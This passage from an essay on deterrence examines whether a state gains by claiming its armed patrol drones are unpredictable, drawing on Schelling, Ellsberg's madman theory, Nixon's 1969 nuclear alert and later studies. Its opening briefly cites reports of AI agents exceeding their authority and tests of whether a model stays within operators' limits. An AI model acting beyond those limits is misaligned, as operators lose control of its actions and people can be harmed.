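Reports of AI agents exceeding their authority make it easier to believe that an owner could lose control, but they don't show that agents do this because a rival government has crossed a line. The tests that troubled OpenAI checked whether a model stayed within its operators' limits, and a drone with the same fault might fire on a fishing boat in harbour. The neighbour could therefore conclude that the owner's software is dangerous and still see no reason to think that keeping its ship at home would protect it.

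The owner needs software that recognises the edge of the zone and the neighbour's ships almost perfectly and is erratic only about whether to fire. An engineer could build this by adding a random number generator to a dependable drone, but the result would be much closer to Schelling's roulette wheel than to an AI that nobody understands.

### Can the owner live with the risk?

The neighbour stays out if it thinks that entering carries more than about a 1% risk of war. With Y at 30, the owner will accept a risk of at most 3.2%, assuming that the neighbour is sure to give way if war doesn't come first. If one shooting in ten leads to war, the drones therefore have to fire on more than about 10% of intruders to deter the neighbour, but the owner should ground them if they fire on more than about 32%.

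An owner that really doesn't understand its drones can't tell whether they fall within this range. If the drones always met the same conditions, it could know how often they would fire without knowing when, just as a casino knows the odds on a roulette wheel but can't predict the next spin. But the neighbour's captains will try new routes and disguises, and past tests may reveal little about how the software would react to them.

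Deterrence also depends on how each government estimates the risk. If the neighbour estimates it at 0.5% and the owner at 5%, the neighbour enters and the owner grounds the drones. The owner does best when the neighbour thinks the drones are very dangerous and the owner knows that they aren't. This gives the owner a strong reason to claim publicly that its software is unpredictable while quietly disabling the weapons. The neighbour can work this out too, which makes the claim harder to believe.

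Payne argues that a system its owner can't stop might frighten an enemy, but that this fear helps compel the enemy only if the enemy hasn't switched on a system of its own. If both sides had such systems, the machines wouldn't feel fear as people do, and it isn't clear when either would back down. If the neighbour answered the owner's announcement with armed drones of its own, the owner would face the risk from both sets of software.

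Milder weapons might serve the owner better. Schelling mentions that tanks facing a riot may lack a believable threat because their guns are too drastic, and that a mildly electrified bumper can protect them instead. The bumper works automatically, and nobody doubts that the crew would use it. Similarly, if a drone reliably dropped a net to foul an intruder's propeller, its owner would be willing to use it every time and wouldn't need to claim that it was out of control.

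### Pretending to be mad

Leaders have tried to gain from seeming unpredictable without any help from computers. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in March 1959, listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would be costly:

- The threatener can bind itself irrevocably.
- It can put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down.
- It can make the victim unsure what would be rational.
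- It can appear to be irrational, or, as with Hitler, actually be so.

The drone owner claims to be using the first method. But if it can ground the drones, it is using one of the last two, because the neighbour then has to wonder whether the owner would have good reason to leave them up, or is reckless enough to do so without one.

Ellsberg also lectured that year on "The Political Uses of Madness". According to History News Network, he, Schelling and Kissinger analysed the idea in the 1950s, but none of them seems to have recommended it at the time. Kissinger came to support it later, when he worked for Nixon.

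Schelling illustrated the idea with Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies bombs to anarchists walks around London with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the trigger. He explains that the explosives keep the police away only because they believe he is the kind of man who would blow himself up along with them. Schelling doubted that the American government could copy him for long, because a government that has to appear responsible can't keep appearing impetuous in its most important decisions.

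An AI does not fully solve this problem. A calm and responsible president could truthfully say that she doesn't know what the drones will do, which is probably the best argument for preferring an unpredictable machine to an unpredictable leader. But a president like that would also ground faulty drones as soon as a ship appeared. To make the neighbour think she would leave them in the air, she has to seem at least a little reckless herself.

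A leader may not have to pretend much to seem unpredictable if, as Pauly and McDermott argue, ordinary emotion already makes leaders hard to predict. A neighbouring state may therefore worry less about whether a drone will fire than about what the two governments will do in the hour after a ship sinks.

#### Nixon's alert

The best-known attempt to signal madness was a nuclear alert in October 1969. The State Department's official history confirms that Nixon secretly placed part of the American forces on alert. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, reports that for nearly three weeks nuclear bombers were on higher alert and missile submarines, tactical aircraft and air defences raised their readiness. Warships also carried out manoeuvres.

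Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) interprets the 1969 nuclear alert as a test of Nixon's "madman theory", meant to show Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball agree. According to the National Security Archive's summary, their later book connects the alert to a year-long effort to end the war quickly on favourable terms. But the evidence for the motive isn't conclusive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that the editors of the official history found "no definitive explanation" in the documents.

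If the alert was a signal, it doesn't seem to have worked. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Newly released papers show Soviets didn’t bite on Nixon’s ‘madman strategy’* recounts that the Paris peace talks were already deadlocked despite earlier signals, including the secret bombing of Cambodia, and the war continued for years afterwards. But one case can't show that feigned madness always fails. Nixon's message was especially hard to read, because foreign observers who noticed American forces moving would still have had to guess that the movements were about Vietnam.

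Nixon didn't fully control the message either. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes commanders who resisted or ignored some of the president's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, in ways that suited their own organisations. The drone owner would also depend on its officers. If the crews who prepare the drones think the policy is insane, they may keep the weapons unloaded, and the government could believe its own threat while the neighbour's spies know that the drones are unarmed.

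#### Do mad leaders get their way?

In a later study of more cases, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, Roseanne McManus (2021) measured leaders' reputations for madness from news coverage and related them to the outcomes of international disputes. She found that such a reputation harmed general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges in ordinary times. It could help in a crisis, but only under certain conditions. Leaders don't acquire these reputations at random, so some of the harm may come from their other traits, such as a habit of picking quarrels.

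*Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), by Joshua Schwartz, who also co-wrote the surveys about Estonia, avoided that problem by using experiments. Respondents read about imaginary leaders, and apparent madness gave a leader some advantage in bargaining with foreigners but reduced his support at home. The result is more favourable to the strategy, though people answering a questionnaire face none of the danger that a real madman would pose. A government with unpredictable drones could likewise lose support among its own voters, who would have to sail past them.

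Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, concluded from the historical record that acting like a madman usually fails. The target may miss the message or not believe it. Even a target that believes the message may refuse to give way, because it doubts a madman would leave it alone afterwards.

### Making it safe to yield

Even if everyone believed in the owner's drones, they would still doubt that complying would keep them safe. A threat needs a believable assurance that complying brings safety. Schelling sometimes controlled his children with vague hints that bad behaviour would make him angry. This impressed one child until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", which implied that behaving well could no longer prevent his anger.

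The drone owner will struggle to make this assurance believable, because it has just told the neighbour that it can't be sure when its drones will fire. The more the neighbour believes that claim, the less reason it has to believe that the drones will hold their fire when the ship turns back.

A state that claims its armed drones are unpredictable could still make compliance safe by limiting their range. Schelling noted that a threat to shoot unconditionally can still deter if the opponent gets out of range by complying. The state could give its drones too little fuel to fly beyond the zone they guard and let neutral inspectors measure the tanks. A neighbour that stayed outside the zone would then be safe even if the software was wildly unreliable. But the state would have to show that it can design its drones carefully, and the neighbour may then ask why it couldn't also design them to hold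 their fire. The two claims are at least consistent, because limiting a drone's fuel is much simpler than giving it good judgement.

Time can also provide some assurance. Schelling pointed out that as long as the neighbour stays out and nothing happens, the threatener is keeping its side of the bargain. But rare faults take a long time to rule out. If the drones had a 1% chance each day of wrongly firing on a ship outside the zone, there would still be about a 5% chance that they went 300 days without doing so. A new version of the software would make much of that record irrelevant.

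If the neighbour's ship is already in the zone when the drones arrive, the owner is practising compellence, and the assurance is harder to provide. The drones that threaten the ship for staying are still overhead as it leaves, and their software might misread its retreat. The owner could mark out a corridor that the drones can't enter and give the ship enough time to reach it. Schelling's example of leaving an enemy a way out is the Greek commander Xenophon, who attacked a hill but left a side open so that the troops holding it could run away.

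The neighbour also has to believe that the owner won't ask for more. If the neighbour gives up the twelve-mile zone, the owner could extend the drones' patrols to eighteen miles and make the same announcement. Blackmailers have this problem too, since a victim who pays once has no guarantee that the demands will stop. The problem is especially bad for a ruler who seems mad, because his promises are as unpredictable as his threats. A level-headed government with erratic drones may be able to make a more believable promise not to ask for more, perhaps by signing a treaty that fixes the boundary, but the treaty wouldn't make the drones any safer.

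If the neighbour thinks that the drones may attack its ships wherever they are, it has a reason to destroy the drones first. It can't deter them with threats, but it can destroy them on the ground with missiles. An announcement meant to keep one patrol ship out of the zone could then lead the neighbour to bomb the island's airfield.
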